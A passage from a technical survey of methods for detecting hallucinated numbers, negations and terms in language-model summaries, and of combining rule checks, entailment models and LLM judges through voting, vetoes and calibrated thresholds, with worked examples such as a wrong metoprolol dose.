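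A cruder check skips the alignment and only searches the source for the number. In the longer version of the patient record, the patient was taking 50 mg twice daily in March, and the dose was reduced to 25 mg in June. If a summary reads, "Since June, the patient has taken metoprolol tartrate 50 mg twice daily," the check misses the error because "50 mg" appears in the record.

| Text | Value | What it measures | Date |
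|---|---|---|---|
| Source, first sentence | 50 mg | Single dose of metoprolol tartrate | March |
| Source, second sentence | 25 mg | Single dose of metoprolol tartrate | June |
| Claim | 50 mg | Single dose of metoprolol tartrate | Since June |

It would match the claim to the June entry, compare 50 mg with 25 mg and flag the error.

Filling in this table is harder than comparing its entries. The June sentence mentions "the dose" without naming the drug, so the program has to connect it to the sentence before. If the summary used "currently" instead of "since June", the program would need another rule to treat the latest entry as current. The comparison is exact, but extraction and alignment usually depend on a trained language model or on hand-written patterns that fit one document format. A prescription table avoids much of the problem because its columns separate drug, dose and date.

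*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes HERMAN, an early attempt to learn the alignment. HERMAN is a model trained to judge whether the source supports each date, number or sum of money in a summary. It reranks a summariser's candidate summaries, moving up those with supported quantities. The chosen summaries had higher precision on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, and people preferred them in a preliminary comparison. Neither result measures how often HERMAN detects wrong numbers, and reranking can't help if every candidate contains the same mistake.

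### Finding what a negation applies to

A rule for negation has to identify the negation's scope, meaning the words it covers. NegEx, a 2001 algorithm for hospital records, does this with lists of phrases. It finds a medical term and looks for a nearby trigger such as "no", "denies" or "without". The trigger negates the terms within a limited stretch of text, which ends early at a word such as "but". Another list holds phrases such as "no increase", which look like negations of a condition but are not.

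NegEx labels the terms in a single text, so a hallucination detector has to run it on both the claim and the source and compare the labels. In the source sentence "The patient has no history of hyperkalaemia", the word "no" negates "hyperkalaemia". The false claim "The patient has a history of hyperkalaemia" contains no negation trigger, so the labels differ and the detector flags the claim.

NegEx can detect when a negation moves from one condition to another, which the simpler method of counting negation words would miss. "No hyperkalaemia, but hypokalaemia in March" and "Hyperkalaemia, but no hypokalaemia in March" each contain one "no". NegEx marks only hyperkalaemia as negated in the first sentence, because the scope of "no" ends at "but", and only hypokalaemia in the second.

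ConText, an extension of NegEx, also labels whether a condition is current, past or hypothetical, and whether it concerns the patient or someone else. If the record lists hyperkalaemia in the patient's mother and the summary attributes it to the patient, NegEx misses the error because it finds no negation in either text. ConText can catch it because its label for the person differs between the two texts.

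Both methods need a term that the two texts share. The record's "Kidney function remained stable" and the correct claim "Kidney function did not change" mean the same thing, but one affirms "stable" and the other negates "change". Without a list that links those words, the rule has nothing to compare. Conditions are also difficult, because changing "unless" to "if" reverses an instruction about a valve without adding or removing any of the usual negation triggers.

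### Looking up technical terms

Rules for terms replace each name with an identifier for its concept. RxNorm, the US drug vocabulary that Gallifant and colleagues used to find brand names, links Lopressor to metoprolol. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines many medical vocabularies and groups their synonyms under shared identifiers. Hyperkalaemia and hypokalaemia have different identifiers there. A detector can therefore accept "Lopressor" in place of "metoprolol" and reject "hypokalaemia" in place of "hyperkalaemia" without estimating how similar the words are.

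The developer still has to choose how precise a match must be. RxNorm has separate entries for metoprolol, metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate. Suppose the source says "metoprolol tartrate". If the detector reduces every drug to its main ingredient, it will accept "metoprolol succinate" in the claim. If it requires identical entries, it will flag "metoprolol", which is less specific but correct. A better rule accepts a broader term in the claim but not a narrower one, and reverses this when the statement is negative.

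Law firms and finance departments usually need their own glossaries. An entry for "net margin" could list "net profit margin" as an accepted variant and "gross margin" as a term that must never replace it. Contracts often define their own terms, so part of the glossary has to come from the contract.

*Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a term list of this kind, built to correct machine-translated exam questions. Its drug names come from the Swedish drug register and Wikidata, and its other medical terms come from Swedish versions of two standard vocabularies. A list of 33 protected terms stops the system from replacing established clinical expressions. Language models propose the corrections, and a program discards objections to valid Swedish and rejects any edit that loses a number. The process corrected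 1,063 of 10,363 questions and left another 624 with a confirmed error but no accepted correction. These counts include errors of meaning and grammar, so they don't measure the term list's accuracy.

Any list of terms will lack some, such as new brand names and local abbreviations. The safest option is to mark these "not checked" and leave the decision to another scorer or a person, because a detector that treats every unlisted term as wrong will flag many correct claims, and one that treats them all as right will miss errors.

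### Rules and a trained checker on the same errors

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) directly compares rules with a trained model in translation. It planted 5,332 errors in translated operator manuals for farm machinery, covering 24 languages. Each test item pairs an English passage with a translation that contains one error. A program changed numbers by a factor of ten or by one digit, and swapped units, such as newton-metres (Nm) for newtons (N). The language model Gemma 4 planted the wording errors, and another model screened them.

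The rule check compares the numbers and units in the two passages and flags any difference. The trained checker is EuroLLM-1.7B, a small language model that Oksanen fine-tuned on 17,295 examples, about half of them with planted errors. It receives both passages and answers "Same meaning", or "Check" followed by a description of the difference. It is not an entailment classifier and compares translations instead of summaries. Its results are averages over three training runs.

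| Test items | Rule check | Trained checker | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number (1,094) | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Wrong unit (383) | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Opposite word (1,098) | – | 93% | – |
| Weakened obligation (756) | – | 96% | – |
| Removed negation (988) | – | 98% | – |
| All five types above | 35% | 90% | 97% |
| Removed condition (1,013) | – | 97% | – |
| Unmodified text (2,016) | 0.8% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
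| Harmless format edit (432) | 37.7% | 12.7% | 38.7% |

(The paper's table prints 8.0% for the rule check on unmodified text, but its prose gives 0.8%. Only the lower figure is possible, because flagging whatever either checker flags can't produce fewer alerts than one checker alone.)

Numbers and units make up 34% of the errors in the first five rows, so the rule check, which caught 35%, missed almost all the others. The trained checker did well on wording but poorly on some changes that a rule catches easily. It caught 86–95% of the numbers made ten times larger, depending on the training run, but only 4–55% of those made ten times smaller. It never caught the change from "Nm" to "N". Its training examples contained numbers that had been doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, and swaps of other units, so it seems to have learned those particular changes instead of how to compare numbers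 and units in general.

The rule check flagged 38% of the 432 harmless items, and nearly all of these false alarms come from two gaps in its normalisation. It doesn't recognise a space as a thousands separator, so it reads "1 500" as 1 and 500, and it treats "N·m" as a different unit from "Nm". It flagged all 158 items with these two kinds of edit, but only about five of the other 274, which have a different decimal separator. A few more rules could remove most of the false alarms, though the right reading of a number depends on the language, since "1.500" usually means fifteen hundred in German.

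Unit conversion is a more serious gap. The rule check would flag 8.5 daNm (decanewton-metres) as different from 85 Nm, although the two are equal. The test contains no converted values, so the published rate doesn't include these false alarms.

The perfect detection rate also depends on the task. A translated passage should contain the same numbers as the original, so the program can compare the two lists without identifying what each number measures. A summary omits most of the source's numbers and may combine several passages. Checking it requires the alignment step that catches the outdated metoprolol dose, and *INVAR-Agri* doesn't test that step.

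### Differences in normal wording

Results on planted errors are also weak evidence of how often an alert on ordinary text is correct. Oksanen read 20 alerts that one version of the trained checker had raised on unmodified Finnish text, and found a real difference in only one. In ten cases, the checker had treated "tulee", a normal Finnish way of expressing a duty, as a weakened "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing negation where the translator had expressed the same restriction in positive words. Oksanen didn't examine the rule check's alerts in this way, so we don't know how many of them were correct.

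A rule that required a word of obligation, such as "must", on both sides would have similar trouble. In the manuals used for training, 40% of the pairs with such a word in the English version had none in a faithful English rendering of the translation. The rule would flag all of these pairs, although many of the translators had just used an imperative instead.

Rewriting text before checking it can remove the errors a detector is looking for, as another of Oksanen's experiments shows. Oksanen trained the same small model to translate the manuals back into English, then used rules to look for the planted errors in its output. Before training, 94% of the weakened obligations were still visible in the English text, but after training only 30% were. The model had learned how the manuals usually phrase instructions, so it often turned "should" back into "must". The share of wrong numbers still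 visible fell less, from 97% to 93%. Meanwhile, the usual measures of translation quality improved. A detector that uses a language model to split or normalise claims could erase errors in the same way, so its rules should also check the original wording.

### Number checks on generated text

Summaries present numbers in many forms, and some make quantitative claims without using a number. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) divides numerical hallucinations in financial summaries into three levels by how a program can detect them.

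| Level | Example | Detection method |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for a currency marker next to a number |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | Extract the number and compare it with the source |
| Covert-implicit | "Revenue increased" | Search for phrases about trends, states and comparisons |

Li and Liu place an unsupported percentage, such as "growth of 11%", at the third level. They tested Mistral-7B, an open language model, before and after fine-tuning on financial text. Each version summarised 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. Any sum of money in a summary of those 120 texts must be invented, so it is easy to detect. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of these summaries, and the fine-tuned model did so in 97%. The fine-tuned models often repeated memorised figures. A version trained further on financial questions and calculations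 wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of all its summaries, whatever the source.

That further training raised the overall rate of invented currency amounts from 82.5% to 90.8%, and Li and Liu conclude that teaching a model arithmetic makes the problem worse. But the increase came entirely from synthetic texts that contained amounts. On excerpts from real annual reports, the rate fell from 90% to 70% when the excerpt contained no amounts, and from 90% to 85% when it did.

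The rules were less reliable when a summary could correctly repeat something from the source. On 40 real excerpts with amounts, they flagged 35% of the original model's summaries as containing invented currency amounts. Li and Liu attribute these flags to correctly copied amounts that matched the search pattern. The third level had the same weakness. On 80 synthetic texts without amounts, the rules flagged 41% of the original model's summaries, mainly because of phrases copied from the source, such as "remained stable". The published hallucination rates for the fine-tuned models may therefore include some correct summaries.

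A number check in a clinical system produced false alarms for a different reason. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes software that estimates whether a heart patient in intensive care will deteriorate, and has a language model write a three-sentence alert. A filter looks for each number in the alert among the values given to the model, and rejects the alert if fewer than 90% match. In a test on 180 alerts generated from past hospital records, the filter rejected three, all wrongly, because they contained the phrase "within the next 12 h". The 12-hour prediction period was correct but missing from the list of permitted values.

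The test contained no planted errors, so it can't show how many wrong numbers the filter would catch. The threshold also repeats the averaging problem, because an alert with ten numbers can pass with one of them wrong. And the filter compares only numbers. A fault elsewhere in the software labelled every change in a blood value as "rising", even when the value was falling, and an alert that repeated this mistake with the right number would pass.

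### Figures that the source doesn't contain

A check that only looks for matching numbers will flag correct totals and differences if the source doesn't state them. To check these, the program has to use the calculation that the claim implies. If it accepts any number it can calculate from numbers in the source, it will accept some wrong claims. For example, it would accept a wrong daily total of 75 mg because the patient record also contains the old dose of 50 mg, and 25 plus 50 is 75.

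In accounting, many of these calculations are known in advance. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and net income must be the same wherever it appears. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested 15 such relationships on the financial statements of 43 large US companies, using 1,942 planted errors, each changing one figure, typically by 0.5% to 20%. The task is to find contradictions within a set of statements rather than between a summary and its source, but the same formulas could check derived figures in a summary.

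| Planted error | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between statements | 738 | 100% |
| Wrong sum within a statement | 516 | 31.0% |
| Mismatch between years | 516 | 14.2% |
| Single figure changed by a set amount | 172 | 32.0% |
| All errors | 1,942 | 52.8% |

The rules raised no false alarms on the 43 original sets of statements because Panda had kept only relationships that hold exactly in those data. When Panda extended the list to 30 relationships, the rules caught every error but also flagged every correct set of statements. The data leave out many line items, so some of the added formulas were incomplete. For instance, one rule required capital expenditure to equal all cash flow from investing, which also includes buying and selling other businesses.

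With a tolerance of 0.01%, the size of an error made little difference. The rules caught a change of any size if it broke one of the 15 relationships and missed it otherwise. The detection rate fell to 38.6% with a tolerance of 1% and to 21.5% with a tolerance of 5%.

General language models also had trouble with missing line items. Panda gave 14 models a checklist of accounting relationships and a sample of 105 sets of statements, of which 43 were correct. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly flagged at least 95% of the correct sets. GPT-4.1 raised 41 false alarms, and in 39 of them it had found a real difference but treated the visible items as a complete list. For Cisco, it added three kinds of asset to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified sums in the checklist may have encouraged this mistake.

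Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors in the sample without a false alarm, but some of the planted figures stood out because they were more precise than the figures around them, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted figures to match the rest, the model's detection rate fell to 79%. Wrong numbers planted in a test should therefore have the same precision as the correct ones.

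When nobody can list the formulas in advance, a language model can write one for each claim and ordinary software can calculate the result. In *LAVA*, Shu, Wang and colleagues used this method to check about 1,000 scanned mortgage documents against a bank's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the formula, a program calculated the result, and another call to a language model checked that the formula matched the rule. If it didn't, the system tried again, up to twice. On the harder of two groups of arithmetic rules, the system gave a wrong answer in 7% of cases, compared with 56% without the separate arithmetic step. Removing that step also removed the check on the formula, so the check may account for some of the improvement. For rules that required several steps of reasoning but little arithmetic, the error rate was 28% with the step and 29% without it.

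For the metoprolol summary, the formula would multiply the single dose by the number of doses per day. The June dose gives 50 mg, so the system would accept a daily total of 50 mg and reject 75 mg. If the model takes the dose from the March entry instead, the result is 100 mg, and the system would reject the correct total.

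## Combining several scorers, in benchmarks and in working systems

In Oksanen's test on operator manuals, the rule check and the trained checker missed different errors, so accepting a flag from either one caught more errors than using one alone. Results like this encourage developers to run several scorers on each claim and combine their results into a consensus verdict. The benefit depends on the combination rule and on whether the scorers miss different errors.

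### Five combination rules

Suppose three scorers check the claim "Metoprolol tartrate 250 mg twice daily was started" against the record, which gives 25 mg. An entailment model returns a support score of 0.96, a language-model judge returns 0.90, and a number check returns 0. Used alone, each scorer would flag any claim that scores below 0.5.

| Rule | How it reaches a verdict | Result for 250 mg |
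|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Flags the claim if more than half of the scorers do | Accepted, two to one |
| Average | Flags the claim if the mean score is below the threshold | Accepted, mean 0.62 |
| Any-flag rule | Flags the claim if at least one scorer does | Flagged |
| Veto | Lets one chosen scorer reject the claim alone | Flagged, if the number check has the veto |
| Trained combiner | Learns from labelled claims how much each score counts | Depends on the training claims |

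The average fails here for the same reason that averaging across sentences can hide a wrong dose. Two high scores outweigh one low score.

A common trained combiner is logistic regression. From the scores $s_1,\dots,s_K$, it estimates the probability that the source supports the claim as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\dots+w_Ks_K)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. With enough wrong numbers among the training claims, the number check can earn such a large weight that it works like a veto. If the training claims contain no wrong numbers, every flag that the check raises for a number is a false alarm, and the combiner learns to discount it.

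### What three scorers gain over one

Suppose that each of three scorers misses 30% of wrong numbers and flags 5% of correct claims. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses an error when at least two of them miss it, which happens with probability

$$3\times0.3^2\times0.7+0.3^3=0.216.$$

The any-flag rule mainly reduces missed errors. It misses an error only when all three scorers miss it, with probability $0.3^3=0.027$, but it raises a false alarm whenever any of the three does, with probability $1-0.95^3=0.143$. The majority vote mainly reduces false alarms, to a rate of only 0.7%.

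These gains shrink if the scorers miss the same claims. In the middle row of the table below, all three scorers miss the same 20% of wrong numbers, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, so each still misses 30% overall.

| Overlap of missed errors | One scorer | Majority vote | Any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Two-thirds of each scorer's misses shared | 30% | 23.4% | 20.2% |
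| Complete | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If the scorers all miss the same 30% of hallucinations, no rule based on their flags can catch them. Even partial overlap in what they miss can remove most of the any-flag rule's advantage while leaving its false-alarm rate at 14.3%.

A tester can plant errors and count how many both scorers miss. If each scorer misses 42 of 140 wrong numbers, they would both miss about 13 by chance. If they both miss 35 instead, the second scorer adds only seven detections to the first one's 98. The tester has to measure this overlap separately for each type of error, because two scorers may miss different reversed statements but the same wrong doses.

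### The case for a veto on numbers

Suppose one of the three scorers is instead a number check that misses 5% of wrong numbers and flags 1% of correct claims, and the other two are entailment models that make identical mistakes. A majority vote still misses 30% of the wrong numbers, because the two models outvote the number check whenever they are wrong. If a flag from the number check is enough to reject a claim, an error gets through only when the check and both models miss it. If the check's misses are independent of the models', this happens in $0.05\times0.30=1.5\%$ of cases. False alarms rise from 5% to about 6%.

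A weighted sum can drown out a number check just as a vote can. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, describe a fact-checking system in which a language model writes 16 candidate verdicts on a claim, using passages from Wikipedia. A DeBERTa entailment model then helps to choose among them. The score for each candidate is

$$0.6\,e+0.2\,v-0.3\max(0,c-e)+0.1\,a+0.1\,b-0.1\,(1-m).$$

Here $e$ and $c$ are the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities from any passage, and $v$ is the average of the six highest entailment probabilities. The terms $a$ and $b$ reward agreement between the language model and the entailment model on the verdict and on the best passages. The term $m$ includes both number matching and a measure of how closely the claim's wording resembles a passage.

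If $e$ and $v$ are both 0.97, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and no passage contradicts the claim, the score is 0.976 when $m$ is 1. It falls to 0.876 when $m$ is 0, which is still far above the system's threshold of 0.55. A wrong number can therefore cause a rejection only if it also changes the entailment model's output.

The full system benefited from a separate verifier. On FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia, the system's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 76.2% when Dixit and Pandey removed the verifier's role in choosing a candidate. They also list an "NLI-only" baseline at 74.5%, but all the baseline's published figures are identical to those of the language model without the added pipeline, so it is unclear whether the baseline measures an entailment model.

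When a rule can veto the other scorers, every false alarm it raises becomes a false alarm of the combined system. Oksanen's rule check and Panda's longer list of accounting rules both raised many. The veto should therefore cover only comparisons the rule can make reliably and leave the rest to the other scorers.

Passing a number check should not count as a vote for the claim. Suppose the source says the patient has "no history of hyperkalaemia" and the claim says "The patient has a history of hyperkalaemia". The claim passes the number check because it contains no number. If a majority vote counts that pass as support, it can help outvote a scorer that detected the missing "no".

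### Why scorers make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Choosing the two best models as judges may therefore be a poor way to get independent judgments.

The paper's main measure is how often two models that both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly choose the same wrong option. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The paper acknowledges that some agreement may only mean that one wrong option is more tempting than the others. The measure doesn't transfer directly to hallucination detection, where there are only two verdicts, because two detectors that are both wrong about a claim always agree. The relevant measure for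 detectors is how often they are wrong about the same claim.

Entailment classifiers can fail on the same claims because some share training data or a base model. SummaC and an early version of HHEM were both trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC, and MiniCheck and HHEM-2.1-Open both build on Flan-T5. If two classifiers learned the word-overlap shortcut from the same sentence pairs, both will probably accept a claim that swaps the buyer and the seller.

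Shared mistakes can also cause false alarms in a vote. In Panda's test on financial statements, nine of the 14 language models flagged at least 95% of the 43 correct sets. A majority vote of all 14 would have flagged at least 34 of those sets.

Asking one model several times offers even less variety, which may be why voting barely helped Liu and Thoma's system on the clinical-trial statements.

Scorers can also fail together when they all receive the same faulty evidence. When Dixit and Pandey examined 250 of their system's errors by hand, retrieval failures were the largest group, mainly because the search had returned passages about the wrong person or thing. The system was also most overconfident on these errors. Adding another scorer would not help if it read the same passages.

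### Benchmarks for combined scorers

*TRUE*, a 2022 benchmark that converted several datasets to a common format, found that large entailment models and methods based on generating and answering questions had complementary strengths. A simple average of the best methods did better than any one of them. The result comes from older scorers and older generated text, and an overall improvement doesn't show that the average caught more wrong numbers.

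*HALT-RAG* (2025) replaces the average with a small classifier, trained for each task on the outputs of two off-the-shelf entailment models and simple signals from the wording. To keep the test fair, it divides the data into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. The system can also abstain when it is uncertain. However, the two entailment models may well miss the same errors, and any signal that measures shared words would favour the 250 mg claim.

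#### Limiting false alarms

The any-flag rule raises more false alarms with every scorer added. To control this, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, make the threshold for each scorer stricter. Their method needs a calibration set of $n$ correct cases. For a new case, scorer $k$ gets the value

$$q_k=\frac{1+n_k}{1+n},$$

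where $n_k$ is the number of correct cases that the scorer rated at least as suspicious as the new one. A value of 0.01 means that only about 1% of correct cases look this suspicious. The method sorts the $K$ values from lowest to highest and flags the case if, for any position $j$,

$$q_{(j)}\le\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}\cdot\frac{j}{K}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and $\epsilon$ is a margin that allows for the limited size of the calibration set. The guarantee holds even when the scorers' mistakes are related, because the fractions are summed.

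With three scorers and a limit of 5%, the thresholds are about 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.7%, ignoring the margin. One scorer is enough to raise a flag if its value is at most 0.9%, two are enough if both values are at most 1.8%, and three are enough if all their values are at most 2.7%.

This lets the number check reject a claim on its own only if it rarely flags correct claims. If it flags 5 of the 999 correct claims in the calibration set, a new flag has the value $6/1000=0.6\%$, which is low enough to reject the claim. If it flags 50 of them, a new flag has the value 5.1%, which is too high to reject the claim without other evidence.

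The guarantee applies to false alarms, whereas Sinha's threshold limited missed errors. It holds with high probability if the calibration set is large enough, but it doesn't help catch errors that leave every scorer's output unchanged.

Li and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-V2.5. The scorers measured how much 20 answers to the same question agreed, without checking them against a source. The performance of single scorers varied a good deal between models and datasets, while the combination did consistently well.

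The labels in this experiment are too coarse to show whether the method catches wrong doses. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer reached 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. "250 mg twice daily" shares three of its four words with "25 mg twice daily" and would score 0.75, so a tenfold error would count as correct.

#### When the data change

A trained combiner might learn weights that work only on its training data. Chauhan and colleagues tested this in 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included maths problems, factual questions, code and long answers about rivers and mushrooms. The scorers again had no source to check against. They measured agreement between answers, the probabilities of the generated words, and the models' own confidence.

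The best combiner had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 30 of 32 model-dataset pairs. The gains were often small. On program code, they were 0.01 to 0.02 for each of the four models.

To test how the combiners handled changed conditions, the researchers trained each one on one dataset and used it on another from the same field, such as a second collection of maths problems. The combiners still beat the best single scorer in 23 of 28 cases, and in 13 they did as well as a combiner trained on the new dataset. Improvements appeared with as few as 100 labelled answers. Logistic regression offered the best balance of accuracy and stability, and its results usually settled after 200 to 300 answers to short questions.

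The researchers chose the best single scorer by its test results, which makes the comparison harder for the combiners. But they also report the best of four combiners in each case, which partly offsets this. Both datasets in each pair came from the same field, so the changes were mild. A hospital that trains a combiner on discharge letters can't assume from these results that it will work on contracts, or on output from a generator that makes more mistakes with numbers.

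### Combined scorers in working systems

#### Microsoft's detection service

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Microsoft built into products based on language models. It has three detectors. An entity recogniser looks for names, dates and similar items that are missing from the source. A DeBERTa entailment model compares the generated text with the source document, and a second DeBERTa model marks individual words that seem unsupported.

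The combiner uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. GPT-4, rather than people, labeled its roughly 10,000 training examples.

On 1,400 internal summaries, the entity recogniser detected 40% of the errors, the entailment model 59% and the word-level model 67%. If their misses were independent, at least one of them would catch 92% of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because two of the three share an encoder and much of their training data. The published benchmark results cover the three detectors and GPT-4 but not the combination, so they don't show how much the combiner adds.

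GPT-4's labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed. GPT-4 was wrong in nine, including five missed hallucinations, and the annotators were wrong in eleven, including ten missed hallucinations. A combiner trained on GPT-4's labels can learn to repeat GPT-4's misses even if one of its detectors reacts to the hallucination.

In a test on 630 key points from summaries, the service flagged 25, and a person confirmed 15 of them. This is a precision (the share of flags that are right) of 60%, though with so few flags the true value could plausibly be from 39% to 79%. The person checked only flagged key points, so the test can't show what share of all hallucinations the service detected. On live traffic, GPT-4's verdicts matched more than 80% of the flags, but that figure is less convincing because the combiner was trained on GPT-4's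 verdicts.

Speed was one reason for using small models. The entailment model took 1.2 seconds per request and GPT-4 took 7.9. The service therefore calls GPT-4 only to rewrite flagged text, which is about 3% of the traffic. The rewriting fixed 10 of the 15 confirmed errors.

#### Customer service

Conversations contain many sentences that no source could support. An entailment model should label "How can I help you today?" as "neutral" when comparing it with a company's help pages, and a detector would then flag a harmless greeting. In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) used customer-service conversations from four large brands to train small encoders to handle both such sentences and factual claims.

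These models did better than existing methods, and adding a small amount of the brands' own data to public datasets helped. Chauhan and colleagues similarly found that 100 labelled answers can be enough for a combiner to improve on single scorers. A company may get more from labelling a few hundred of its own sentences than from adding another general-purpose scorer.

#### A sensitive detector followed by a second judge

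Two scorers can work in sequence instead of voting, with the second checking only what the first has flagged. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) uses such a cascade to evaluate an Android app that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The cascade does not run in the app, which works offline and is still a research prototype.

Each configuration produced 2,989 answers from passages of medical guidelines. Lynx-70B, a language model built to detect hallucinations, scored the answers first. GPT-5 then sorted those it flagged into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. With the app's language model and a plain prompt, GPT-5 confirmed 79 hallucinations and removed 90 omissions and refusals. With the improved prompt that the app now uses, it confirmed 99 and removed 33.

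Ren reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for Lynx, so a person reading its flags directly would often have found no hallucination. The published counts suggest a higher range, 0.47 to 0.93 across nine configurations, even though they leave out a few unclear cases. The lower figures may come from a separate check.

A cascade reduces false alarms, but it can't recover errors the first scorer missed, so the first scorer needs a very high detection rate. The second scorer can also discard real errors. If the first catches 95% of errors and the second confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

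It isn't clear that Lynx has one. For each configuration, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 answers that Lynx had passed, then used the results to estimate the overall hallucination rate. This raised the estimate from 3.3% to 23.1% for the app's current configuration, and the estimate for the wordiest model reached 96%. Ren considers the higher figures unreliable because GPT-5 counted medically sound details as hallucinations when they were absent from the three passages provided.

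That objection is reasonable if the question is whether the advice is correct. But in source checking, an addition is unsupported even if it is true, and the main results also count unsupported additions as hallucinations when Lynx has flagged the answer. Although imprecise, the higher estimates suggest that Lynx may miss many more unsupported additions than its description as a high-recall detector implies.

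Ren also argues that because GPT-5 comes from a different model family, the audit "shares no blind spot with what it audits". The evidence on correlated errors doesn't support such a strong claim. Using a model from a different developer should reduce shared errors, but accurate models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

A scorer that works well on one task may fail on a related one. Ren found that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, came closest to physicians' overall rate of approval when grading medical answers. But Ren rejected it for hallucination detection because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

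#### Withholding instead of correcting

Disagreement between scorers shows that a claim is doubtful, but it doesn't supply the correct value, such as the right dose. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports a 2026 benchmark of six methods for making language model output more reliable. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks did better than paid models, and errors in the first extraction step limited what later checks could achieve.

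Withholding records can make a system look more accurate while it delivers fewer correct results. Suppose a program extracts 1,000 doses and gets 900 right. A vote then withholds 150 of them, 70 wrong and 80 right. The remaining 850 are 96.5% accurate, up from 90% for the full set, but the number of correct doses delivered falls from 900 to 820. The delivered doses still include 30 wrong ones, and a person has to deal with the 150 withheld records.

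This may be a good trade in a hospital, where a missing dose is usually safer than a wrong one. But the developer should report both accuracy and yield, the share of all records that the system delivers correctly. Here the yield has fallen from 90% to 82%.

### How much work is left for reviewers

Suppose a system checks 10,000 claims, of which 1% are wrong. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 90 of the 100 wrong claims and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Reviewers get 585 flags, and only 15% of them are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the claims is wrong and the detector has detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the precision is

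$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}.$$

The table compares this detector with the three scorers from the earlier example, again assuming that their mistakes are independent. The review time allows two minutes per flag.

| Method | Wrong claims flagged | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 90% detection | 90 | 495 | 15% | 19.5 hours |
| Majority vote of three scorers | 78 | 72 | 52% | 5 hours |
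| Any-flag rule with three scorers | 97 | 1,412 | 6% | 50 hours |

The any-flag rule finds 19 more wrong claims than the majority vote, but its flags take ten times as long to review. The 45 extra hours may be worthwhile for medical doses but probably not for meeting summaries. Reviewers who find an error in only one of every 16 flags may also start approving claims without reading them carefully, which would cancel some of the gain.

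Using different rules for different types of error can reduce this load. A flag from a reliable number check can go straight to a reviewer, while a drop in an entailment score with no clear cause might need confirmation from a second scorer. The reviewer should see the claim next to the relevant source passage, with the reason for the flag, such as "250 mg in the summary, 25 mg in the record".

#### Who should review the flags

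A careful reader without medical training can compare 250 mg with 25 mg, but deciding whether Lopressor is an acceptable replacement for metoprolol tartrate takes a pharmacist, a clinician or a reliable drug list. Similarly, a lawyer should decide whether a changed "must" matters in a contract, and an accountant should decide whether two profit figures measure the same thing.

MAM-AI left this step unfinished. In a separate test on Kenyan case descriptions, a language-model judge labelled 31 answers as dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the labels and classified about four as unjustified and many of the others as correct, including one for a syphilis dose of benzathine penicillin that was about ten times too low. Ren notes that these assessments came from a language model, that the author lacks the clinical expertise to confirm them, and that qualified clinicians still need to review them.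 Clinicians remain responsible for the result even when a second model sorts the cases.

InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes a system in which language models draft suspicious activity reports for financial institutions. Two layers of judges evaluate the drafts, fixed tests can block the release of a new software version, and people remain part of the process. The "zero-hallucination compliance" that the article promises is very hard to demonstrate. Even if reviewers found no errors in 300 randomly chosen reports, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

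Checking a few unflagged claims won't reveal much about missed errors either. In the first example above, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged claims are wrong, so a random sample of 300 would have a 73% chance of containing none of them. Planting errors is a better way to measure the detection rate, but sampling real unflagged claims is still worthwhile because it can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

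#### Results by type of error

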